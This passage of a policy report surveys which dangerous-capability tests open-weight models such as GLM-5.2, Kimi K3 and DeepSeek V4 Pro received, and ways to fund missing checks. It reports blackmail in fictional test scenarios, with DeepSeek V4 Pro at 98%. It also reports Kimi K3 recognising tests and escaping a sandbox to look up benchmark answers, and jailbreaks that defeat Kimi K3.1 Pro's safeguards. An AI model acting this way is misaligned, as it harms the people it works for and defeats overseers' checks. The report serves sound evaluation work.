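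Some results should lead to the expensive test whatever the model's estimated ability:

- The model solves a task that almost no earlier model could solve.
- Its score is still rising when it reaches the token limit.
- The evaluator could not remove its refusals or reproduce the developer's scores.
- The estimate rests on one benchmark, as it did for Kimi K3.

For biology, evaluators can use the 2025 trial as a reference point. If a model's answers and practical advice are clearly worse than those of the mid-2025 models, the trial's result probably applies to it. If they are better, the evaluator needs new evidence, first from experts checking the model's advice and then, if the advice is good enough to follow, from an uplift study.

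The procedure would save the most on weaker and less well-known models, which often go untested. The modest cyber evaluation would cost $98,000 to $119,000 per large model on rented hardware. Screening ten such models and evaluating four of them would cost roughly $480,000 to $590,000, compared with $980,000 to $1.19 million for evaluating all ten. If all ten were close to the frontier, they would all need the full evaluation, and screening would only add to the cost.

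When an evaluator skips the expensive test, the report should give readers enough information to judge the gap:

- which test was skipped, and whether the reason was cost, time or a low score on the screen
- the number of tasks and attempts, the token limit, the scaffold, and whether the model could still refuse
- the highest success rate that the results cannot rule out
- which figures are measurements, which are imputed, and which are forecasts that depend on a fitted curve
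- what would reopen the question, such as a better scaffold or a popular fine-tuned copy

After ten failed attempts at a cyber range, for example, the report should give the 26% upper limit on the model's success rate worked out earlier. If it said only that the model "did not complete the range", most readers would assume a much lower number.

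## Finding which dangerous-capability checks were left out

Few open-weight models get the tests that releasing their weights makes necessary. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the testing of 37 open-weight model families for the research organisation RAND. They argue that existing methods, mostly designed for closed models, overlook risks that open weights create, and they propose four approaches (PE1 to PE4) to cover those risks. One family met the standard for all four approaches, and most met it for none. Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after looking for tests of tampering in developers' technical reports. The two reviews are not independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both.

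The RAND review stops at April 2026. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out later, so anyone who wants to know what their evaluators skipped has to compare the published results with a list of checks. A reasonable list for severe harm has six:

- a cyber range
- a test of dangerous biology knowledge
- a biology uplift study
- a test of autonomy, meaning how long a task the model can complete without help
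- a test of deception or sabotage, meaning whether the model misleads or works against the people who use it
- worst-case fine-tuning

If a result is missing, either nobody ran the test or somebody ran it and kept the result private. Outsiders can rarely tell which unless the evaluator says so.

### Reading CAISI's report on GLM-5.2

CAISI discloses the limits of its GLM-5.2 assessment, but some of the most important ones appear only in the appendix. In the summary, CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. According to the appendix, this benchmark measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. A model that gave long, wrong answers would therefore look more dangerous than one that gave short, correct ones. Accuracy matters a great deal here because wrong advice from the models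 was one reason novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained so little from them.

CAISI also states in the appendix that it left every model's refusals in place, so the lack of testing with refusals removed is one of the few omissions outsiders can be sure of.

How safe GLM-5.2 looked depended heavily on how CAISI worded its requests. The model refused most of 30 written requests that stated a malicious purpose and asked for help with cyberattacks. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused the attack-building tasks CAISI gave it as an agent.

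Another evaluator, the safety nonprofit SaferAI, partly filled the gap in biology. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. This is some evidence about the model's ability as well as its willingness to do such tasks, though the article gives no scores.

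Cyberattack is the best-covered subject. UK AISI ran GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones and other ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) used the same three sets of tasks as the company's test of Kimi K3. It placed GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability near that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable. The closed models did better on multi-stage attacks, none of which GLM-5.2 solved. All three evaluators broadly agree about GLM-5.2's cyber ability, and none of them reports fine-tuning the model to attack better.

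CAISI's report has no results on deception, biology uplift, or autonomy outside cyber and software work. Its agent-security test covers attacks on the model by outsiders and is easy to mistake for a test of deception, but it doesn't check whether the model misleads its user.

Even the published numbers should be read with some care. CAISI dated the report 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished this version on or after that date, at least a month after the weights came out. The report gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4%, whereas the joint British and American report on Kimi K3, published on 23 July, gives 24%. A change in the test setup could explain the difference. The difference is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models, but large enough to matter when comparing open-weight models with each other.

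### Kimi K3 and the limits of a hosted test

UK AISI and CAISI said they ran only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were public. The joint report, last updated on 12 August, still covers only the original selection, although by then anyone could run the model on their own machines.

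The joint report doesn't cover biology or the model's honesty. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tried to fill both gaps. He used the model through Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active, and through another host that ran the official weights with reasoning off and no filter.

The choice of service changed the results greatly. Moonshot's service returned an empty answer to 93% of the harmless questions from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons. An evaluator who counted those empty answers as refusals would have been measuring Moonshot's filter, which doesn't apply when somebody runs the weights privately. On a test of whether the model stays truthful when it has an incentive to lie, Kimi K3 scored 0.94 through Moonshot and 0.51 through the other host.

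Agarwal also tested whether the model would blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. It did in 4% of 100 attempts through Moonshot's service and in 22 to 26% through the other host, depending on how he graded the answers. The two setups differ in both reasoning and filtering, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Kimi K3 also usually recognised the scenario as a test. It did so in all 100 transcripts Agarwal read himself, and in 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers devised the scenario. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so neither percentage is a good forecast of how often it would attempt blackmail there.

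On the biology part of WMDP, Kimi K3 answered 88.9% of 1,273 questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is more than two years old and still scored within four points of Kimi K3, the questions are too easy to show whether Kimi K3 has reached a dangerous level. Its score does show that it has no obvious gap in its biology knowledge.

One person ran this small audit, and its reporting has flaws. An appendix gives the range between the two setups as 22% to 26%, but the main text gives 4% for one of them. Agarwal published most of his logs, but not Kimi K3's answers to individual biology questions, so nobody can recheck the biology score from the public files. The audit is still the fullest public evidence on Kimi K3's dangerous capabilities other than cyberattack, and it probably cost very little.

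In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated, and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The incident suggests that the model's behaviour is worth testing more thoroughly. A single escape doesn't show how often the model would do this or what it would do with more at stake.

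### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the older Kimi models

CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, soon after the model's release in April. The report covered nine benchmarks in five areas, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) lists the areas as cyber, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics. These are good areas for measuring how far the model trails its competitors, but they include only one of the subjects in which evaluators usually look for severe harm.

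Even the cyber results are incomplete. The score on the hacking exercises is imputed, and CAISI's later comparison with GLM-5.2 has no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Token prices probably don't explain the missing score, since UK AISI estimates that ten cyber-range attempts with this model cost only about $12. CAISI runs the weights on servers it rents, which costs more, but timing may matter more than either expense, because CAISI tested the model in April and may have started using ExploitBench only later.

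The most worrying public result on DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a test in which Agarwal included it only for comparison with Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail in 98% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Its responses identified the scenario as a test only 1% of the time. One artificial scenario is not enough to call a model dangerous, but a result this extreme warrants follow-up tests with other scenarios and with tools.

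CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows how an evaluator's priorities shape coverage. The published results cover cyber, software, science, mathematics and political censorship, but not biological threats. To test for censorship, CAISI asked questions in four languages and measured how often the answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. They did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Asking a similar number of questions about biological threats would not have cost much more, although someone with the right expertise would have had to write them.

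Kimi K2.5, the next main model in the series, scored about 200 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a task were about a third as high. Researchers outside Moonshot also tested its safety in *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026), by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, which Agarwal cites. Anyone who looked only at government reports would miss this evaluation.

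### What Z.ai and Moonshot tested themselves

Z.ai published no cyberattack results for GLM-5.2, but two months later it did for GLM-5.3. It reported scores on the cyber benchmarks ExploitBench and CyberGym, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai deliberately trained the new model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, Axios reports, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

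The delay could do little for safeguards that users can remove. Neither benchmark measures what GLM-5.3 could do if an attacker trained it further. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI got from the model are stronger evidence of real-world danger than most benchmark scores, but they cover only one kind of attack on one program.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by trying to make the released model worse at hacking. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot then compared the result with a version it had trained without the cuts, using an in-house test in which models exploit real software flaws. Constantin gives the scores:

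| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. If repeated attempts are independent, an attacker who tries each task twice with the released model would solve 96% of them, more than the uncut version solves in one try. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the figure would be lower, but retrying is an easy way to recover much of the lost ability.

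Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash supports its statement that the release did not push the limits, at least on this test. Outsiders cannot check any of these scores without the tasks, the number of attempts and the token budget, but they could compare the released model with others using their own tests.

The comparison also suggests a next test, fine-tuning the released weights on hacking tasks to see how quickly the score climbs back towards 90.5%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Unless Moonshot also retrained Kimi K3 from scratch, the cuts can only have affected this later stage, and the model probably retains what Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering might not work well for hacking anyway. Casper and colleagues find filtering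 most durable when developers remove whole fields of science, and consider it an open question whether it works for hacking, because attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge.

FAR.AI published an outside test of Kimi K3.1 Pro five days after the weights were due. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model helped with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under a simple attack. The test measured the model's safeguards and does not establish whether its help was accurate enough to cause harm.

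### Coverage by model and check

In the table, "Tested" means a published result addresses the check directly, and "In part" means the published result is narrow, second-hand or from a test too easy to be informative. "None found" means no public result had been found by early December 2026, though somebody may have run the test privately.

| Model | Cyber range | Biology knowledge | Biology uplift | Autonomy | Deception or sabotage | Worst-case fine-tuning |
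|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested | In part | None found | None found | In part | None found |
| GLM-5.2 | Tested | In part | None found | None found | None found | None found; CAISI did not run it |
| Kimi K3 | Tested | In part | None found | None found | In part | None found |
| GLM-5.3 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
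| Kimi K2.5, Mistral Large 4, Amazon Ergo | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Kimi K2.5 has at least one outside safety evaluation, and the other two models may too, so the last row is not evidence that anyone skipped a test.

Of the 30 entries for the first five models, 3 are "Tested", 5 are "In part" and 22 are "None found". The two newest models have the emptiest rows even though they are the most capable. Both have other cyber results, such as Epoch AI's work with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's in-house test, but none on a cyber range. These gaps are consistent with CAISI having stopped publishing by August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

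The autonomy column is empty because METR has logged no results for an open-weight model since Kimi K2 Thinking. That model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take 15 minutes, according to a comment under the forum post *How far behind are open models*. Current open-weight models can almost certainly handle much longer tasks. UK AISI's cyber ranges also measure a kind of autonomy, but when a model stalls on one, the institute cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

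Nobody appears to have run an uplift study or published worst-case fine-tuning results for any of the five models, although methods for both exist. Wallace and colleagues showed that further training could remove gpt-oss's refusals without making the model less capable, so this kind of test fairly measures what the model can do.

### How much of this cost explains

Evaluators rarely say why they left out a test, and none has cited cost for these models. UK AISI and CAISI cited Kimi K3's hosting setup, and METR cites its limited capacity and its focus on autonomous AI. Readers have to infer any other reasons from prices, dates and the tests that evaluators did run.

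Prices suggest that cost is the main obstacle for only some of the checks. The estimates below are for one model the size of Kimi K3, run on eight B300s rented at the late-November price. They use Bowley's rates for specialists and assume that the tasks already exist.

| Missing check | What the estimate covers | Cost per model | Likeliest main reason (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | One week, two specialists | $25,000–30,000 | Evaluators' priorities, or unpublished results |
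| Biology knowledge | One day of hardware, 50 hours of expert grading at $150 an hour | About $10,000 | Expertise, access and secrecy |
| Autonomy | Two weeks, two specialists | $49,000–60,000 | Limited staff time at METR |
| Deception or sabotage | One week, one specialist | $20,000–22,000 | Lack of interest, and doubts about the method |
| Biology uplift | Participants' pay for a trial the size of the 2025 one | $1.2 million | Cost and time |
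| Worst-case fine-tuning | Computing for an attacker like the one OpenAI assumed | Up to $1 million | Cost for outsiders, incentives for developers |

Ten of the 22 empty entries are in the two expensive columns. Filling the other twelve would cost roughly $370,000 to $440,000 in total, which is about half a percent of UK AISI's annual budget, or around 4% of CAISI's. A shortage of money cannot fully explain gaps that small, although a shortage of staff might. The estimate also leaves out the management time needed to start several projects at once, and the value of any closed-model tests that these would displace.

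Developers could afford most of the checks too. By CAISI's figures, Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. A modest cyber evaluation on rented hardware would have cost about 0.1% of its 2025 revenue. A $1 million programme of worst-case fine-tuning would have cost about 1%, which a fast-growing company might reasonably hesitate over but could pay. Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and delayed it, after doing neither for GLM-5.2. This suggests a change in Z.ai's priorities rather than in what it could afford. Z.ai also had more reason to look, because GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking.

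Some tests take too long to run before release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July with the weights due on 27 July, and it allowed 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those periods are long enough for a cyber range or a set of questions, but far too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the 2025 one. A deadline explains only why a test didn't happen before release, and GLM-5.2's weights have been public since June, so a deadline can't explain any tests it still lacks.

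Evaluators can have trouble getting access to the models they need, even when they are testing one with open weights. Before the weights are released, they have to use someone else's servers, where a filter can ruin a biology test, as Agarwal's results for Kimi K3 show. They may also need closed models for grading or comparison. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key, citing prohibited biological use, after he had used its models to answer and grade biology questions. He found no sign that this had damaged the results he had already collected, but a small evaluator who lost access halfway through might not be able to finish. The nonprofit SaferAI could not complete its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often.

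Expertise probably matters most in biology. Writing hard questions about biological threats and judging the answers takes specialists, and the best questions cannot be public because they might help an attacker or end up in training data. A government that found a model dangerously good at biology might also have sound reasons not to publish the details. "None found" is therefore weaker evidence of a skipped test in the biology column than in the others.

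Policy can also leave open-weight models out for reasons unrelated to price. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models apparently excludes them. The exclusion covers American open models as well as Chinese ones, so the difficulty of getting foreign companies to cooperate is not the only reason for it. MacCarthy calls the programme secretive, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials test open-weight models some other way.

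The simplest explanation for the empty entries under deception is lack of interest, though that is hard to prove. Agarwal tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and two closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, working alone and mostly through ordinary commercial services. An organisation with a few specialists could repeat his scenarios on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within a week or two. Some organisations may have decided that such tests are not worth running while models detect them so easily, which would be defensible if they said so.

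Worst-case fine-tuning costs an outside evaluator much more than it costs the developer. An outsider has to rent the hardware, collect the training data and learn how to train a model with nearly three trillion parameters. Moonshot already has the machines, the staff and a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking data. Running that version on a cyber range would cost Moonshot little more than the attempts themselves, and would give a first estimate of what a determined attacker could recover from the released weights.

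## Choosing a way to pay for the missing checks

About $6 million a year would pay for a solid set of tests on every major open-weight release. Governments, AI developers, hosting companies, large users and donors could provide the money. Most importantly, the tests should still happen when the developer does not cooperate, since it may be abroad and may earn little from a model it gives away. A fund that governments or large AI companies pay into, and that picks its own evaluators, suits open-weight models better than a fee on each release.

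### An illustrative annual budget

The budget assumes twelve major releases a year, slightly more than the recent pace of about ten, at $500,000 each. It also assumes models the size of Kimi K3, tasks that already exist, and the earlier prices for rented hardware and specialists. The last two rows of the table are guesses.

| Item for one release | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks and a cyber range | $110,000 |
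| Biology knowledge, with experts grading the answers | $10,000 |
| Autonomy | $55,000 |
| Deception or sabotage | $20,000 |
| Limited worst-case fine-tuning | $200,000 |
| Management, upkeep of the tests and publication | $105,000 |
| Total | $500,000 |

The fine-tuning money would rent 64 B300 GPUs for six days and pay two specialists for about eight weeks. The half spent on computing is only a tenth of what OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend.

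Twelve of these packages cost $6 million. That leaves out uplift studies, repeats and modified copies of the models, known as derivatives.

| Addition | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic package | 12 releases at $500,000 | $6.00 million |
| More attempts | 59 cyber-range attempts per model instead of 10, at up to $410 each | $0.24 million |
| Later retest | First four checks again after six months, with better scaffolds | $2.34 million |
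| Derivatives | Cheap screen of 24 copies at $12,000, full cyber evaluation of four | $0.73 million |
| Uplift studies | Two trials at $2 million | $4.00 million |
| Total | | $13.31 million |

The $2 million for a trial includes the $1.2 million estimated earlier for participants' pay and an assumed $800,000 for laboratory space, materials and supervisors. Running a trial for all twelve releases would raise the total to about $33 million. Extra attempts at a cyber range add at most 4% to the basic budget, so a funder has little reason to limit them.

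### The options side by side

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Option | Who bears the cost | Does it reach a foreign developer that gives weights away? | Who picks the evaluator | When money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger public budgets | Taxpayers | Yes, the government can download the weights | The government | One to two years |
| Fees or a levy | Developers, hosts or large users | Mainly through local hosts and users | The agency that collects the money | Two years or more, since it needs a law |
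| Pooled fund | Large AI companies, perhaps with donors | Yes, even if the developer pays nothing | The fund | Months, if companies join voluntarily |
| Compute credits and public compute | Technology companies or taxpayers | Yes, if the credits work on rented chips | The evaluator, once a donor has chosen whom to support | Days to months |
| Condition of government purchase | The seller, then taxpayers through prices | Only if somebody sells the model to the government | Usually the seller | Months after new contract rules |
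| Shared results | Whoever ran the test | Yes | Whoever ran the test | At once, for finished tests |

### Larger public budgets

Public money is the most direct way to pay for testing a model when its developer will not. A government can pay others to run the tests. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming. The UK AI Security Institute says it can provide more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

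Funding for evaluations may arrive before there are enough people able to do them. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. It suggests giving the work to institutions with a record of serving the public interest, for example by pairing RAND's expertise in national security with a nonprofit's expertise in civil rights.

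A government that pays for tests can also hide the results or choose models for political reasons, and CAISI's silence since the summer makes this a serious objection. Grants to several independent groups, each with the right to publish, would reduce the risk. The government could still punish an unwelcome report by refusing to renew a grant, so paying for several years in advance would help.

Subsidies could also reward developers for skipping tests. If one developer spends $500,000 on testing while a competitor spends nothing and waits for the government to do it, the first developer ends up $500,000 worse off. This is a bigger concern with an established company like Z.ai than with a small team that would not have run the tests anyway.

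A government can limit the damage by charging any developer that is within its legal reach and can afford to pay. For other developers, it can publish which tests each one left out and what the public paid to run them. It should also pay evaluators directly and give the developer no money. These measures don't fully remove the incentive to wait, but leaving a dangerous model untested to punish its developer would mostly hurt other people.

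### What drug-review fees show

American drug companies help pay for the government's review of their products. Congress first let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge them in 1992. For fiscal 2027, the fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, and companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product. By law, application fees provide 20% of the revenue and annual fees provide 80%, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Base revenue for 2027 is about $1.5 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

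The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law that introduced the fees, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source, so an equally large public budget might have worked as well.

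Faster reviews may have let through more unsafe drugs. The fee law came with target dates for decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2005. Severe safety problems later emerged with 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*.

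Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so the true gap could be from about 2 to 18 percentage points. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter had revised his figures after the FDA pointed out mistakes, though he said the agency's records contained errors too. The near-deadline drugs may also have been harder to assess in the first place.

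The benefits of faster access to drugs were probably larger than the harm. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and put the extreme upper limit of the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew at about 56,000. An AI evaluator could take the money without the deadlines, since nobody has to wait for its approval before using an open-weight model.

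Fees can also make an agency dependent on the industry it reviews. In 2022, they covered 66% of the budget of the FDA's human drugs programme, according to the *FDA User Fee Issue Brief* (2023) from ASPE, the US health department's policy office. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) says these fees were meant to supplement public funding, not replace it, and warns that cuts at the FDA threaten that balance.

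### Fees for open-weight models

A drug company pays because it cannot sell a new drug without approval, but an open-weight developer needs no approval to put its weights online. A foreign developer could also ignore the bill for the checks, much as it might ignore an EU fine.

A law can at least define the fee to cover free releases. The draft in *The Frontier Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) counts making a model available for modification or copying as deploying it. A fee based on that definition would apply to a developer that published its weights.

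Hosting companies and large users are easier to bill. If an AI levy copied the 20/80 split of the drug fees, fees on the twelve releases would raise $1.2 million of the $6 million, or $100,000 each. Annual charges would raise the other $4.8 million. If 20 hosting companies each served five of the models, each would pay $48,000 per model per year and probably pass some of that on to its customers. People who run the weights on their own machines would pay nothing.

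A fee on each release might discourage developers from publishing weights. A $500,000 fee would be about 0.5% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but it could end a university's project. Exceptions like those for drug fees would help. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application or when the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation, and most applications for rare-disease drugs are exempt. Charging hosts instead of developers would help even more, because nobody would pay until the model earned money.

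An AI waiver should remove the fee but not the test. Charges on popular models could pay for testing the exempt ones.

### A pooled fund and the Gujarat trial

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. That was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time, so even the smallest contribution would have covered the $6 million budget. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long.

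The best evidence for this arrangement comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required some factories to submit a yearly pollution audit, and at first each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

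1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whereas factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

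Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement. The factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones improved most. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall in emissions.

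Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much central payment achieved by itself. They also caution that the results may not apply in other sectors. They had raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial did not test whether factories would pay into one. Gujarat answered part of that question in 2015, when it adopted the reforms statewide. According to J-PAL, factories now pay a fixed cost and software assigns the auditors at random.

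The price of an audit also matters. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than most factories were paying, and some auditors probably skipped some measurements. If an AI fund offered $50,000 for a cyber evaluation that costs $110,000, it could expect similar shortcuts.

Checks would be easier to repeat on open-weight models than in factories. Repeating the first four checks in the package for a fifth of the releases would cost about $470,000 a year.

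Accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy from pollution testing. If two pollution readings differ, one of them is probably wrong, but a second AI evaluator may get a higher score than the first simply by trying harder. The fund could instead give evaluators a bonus if a second team with the same token budget could not beat their best result.

Under a pooled fund, companies with large closed models would pay for most of the tests of the free models they compete with, while an open-weight developer with $100 million of capital spending would owe only $50,000. The closed-model companies might then press the fund to look for faults in the open-weight models. To guard against this, the fund could publish a rule for choosing models, such as testing the twelve highest scorers on a public index, and give contributors no say in choosing the evaluator.

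### The clearinghouse proposal

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, applies similar ideas to AI auditing in the United States. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the developers or by firms the developers select. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would oversee private auditors and match them with companies. They want the government to supervise auditors instead of doing the tests because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

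**Accreditation.** Auditors would have to meet minimum standards before the clearinghouse gave them work. A White House accord released a day after the memo asks developers to bring in outside assessors but does not define who qualifies, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. A possible starting point is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which says evaluators should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept any payment that depends on their findings.

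California may have a list of approved evaluators first. In August, its legislature passed a bill, SB 813, that requires the state to certify independent testing organisations by January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

AI companies would fund the checks through voluntary fees. If five companies split the $6 million annual budget equally, each would pay $1.2 million. Companies that expected bad results could stay out, and the remaining members would have to pay more.

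The neutral clearinghouse would assign auditors to audits, so a developer could no longer shop around for a lenient firm. Shopping for lenient auditors was a central weakness of Gujarat's old system.

The memo's summary of the plan sets no separate terms for open-weight models. An opt-in fee would put no pressure on a foreign developer that gives its weights away. Even in Gujarat, where factories risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, about three in ten submitted none during the trial, although some of those had closed or did not need one.

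Congress could extend the plan by letting the clearinghouse spend part of its fees on testing models whose developers had not joined. An assigned auditor would need only the public weights. Members might resent paying for this, but they would benefit from credible tests of models that compete with theirs.

A compulsory alternative would cover more companies. A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation that AI companies would run and a government agency would supervise. Foreign AI developers would have to follow its rules but would have no vote. Companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the agency, so the government could regulate the use of a model even when it can't regulate the developer.

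Critics fear that the industry would control such a body. The proposal relies on careful governance and oversight rules to prevent this. Allies may still be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded body set international standards, a concern discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

### Compute credits and public compute

Credits are the fastest option, but they can leave an evaluator awkwardly dependent on the company it is investigating. According to Stan, METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A small grant could not easily have covered that cost, but the credits made OpenAI the sponsor of an inquiry into its own agents. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

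This conflict is easier to avoid with open-weight models. An evaluator can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on any suitable cloud service, so the credits do not have to come from Moonshot. A donor can also give the credits before testing starts, with no conditions on the findings, and the evaluator can disclose the gift. These terms would not help if the donor sold a competing model and supported only tests of its rivals.

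Hardware accounts for about $204,000 of the $500,000 package. Credits for rented chips could therefore cover up to $2.4 million of the $6 million budget, but the evaluators would still need $3.6 million for staff and other costs. Credits that work only on a closed model's API would cover much less.

Public computing avoids the commercial conflict. The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of it. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that governments and philanthropists could also fund computing for independent researchers. Evaluators may have to wait for a public machine, so this option works better for planned retests than for newly released models.

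### Testing as a condition of government purchase

A government can refuse to buy a model until somebody has tested it. The US Office of Management and Budget already requires federal agencies to make sure their AI models are accurate and ideologically neutral. But Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* warns that agencies that rely on sellers' own tests only pass the problem along. An agency would do better to choose the evaluator itself and add the cost to the contract.

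Car safety shows that buyers can encourage testing even when the law doesn't require it. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997, and manufacturers take part voluntarily, according to *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*. But car buyers want to protect the people in the car, while a government department that buys a chatbot, like the large companies described earlier, has little direct use for a dangerous-capability test.

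Purchasing rules also miss models that no government buys, including some that attackers may prefer. A government could cover more models by requiring contractors to disclose every open-weight model in their products and provide a dangerous-capability evaluation of each. The requirement would apply to a Chinese model in an American company's software even if the model's developer never dealt with the US government. It would also help the government track these models, which the House Homeland Security Committee described as difficult.

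The rule should let contractors rely on an existing independent evaluation of the same weights. Otherwise ten contractors that use GLM-5.3 might pay for ten nearly identical tests.

### Sharing results

Organisations often pay for the same test more than once. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each run overlapping tests because earlier results are available only as a single score.

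The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, has created a shared format called Every Eval Ever. It has three main parts:

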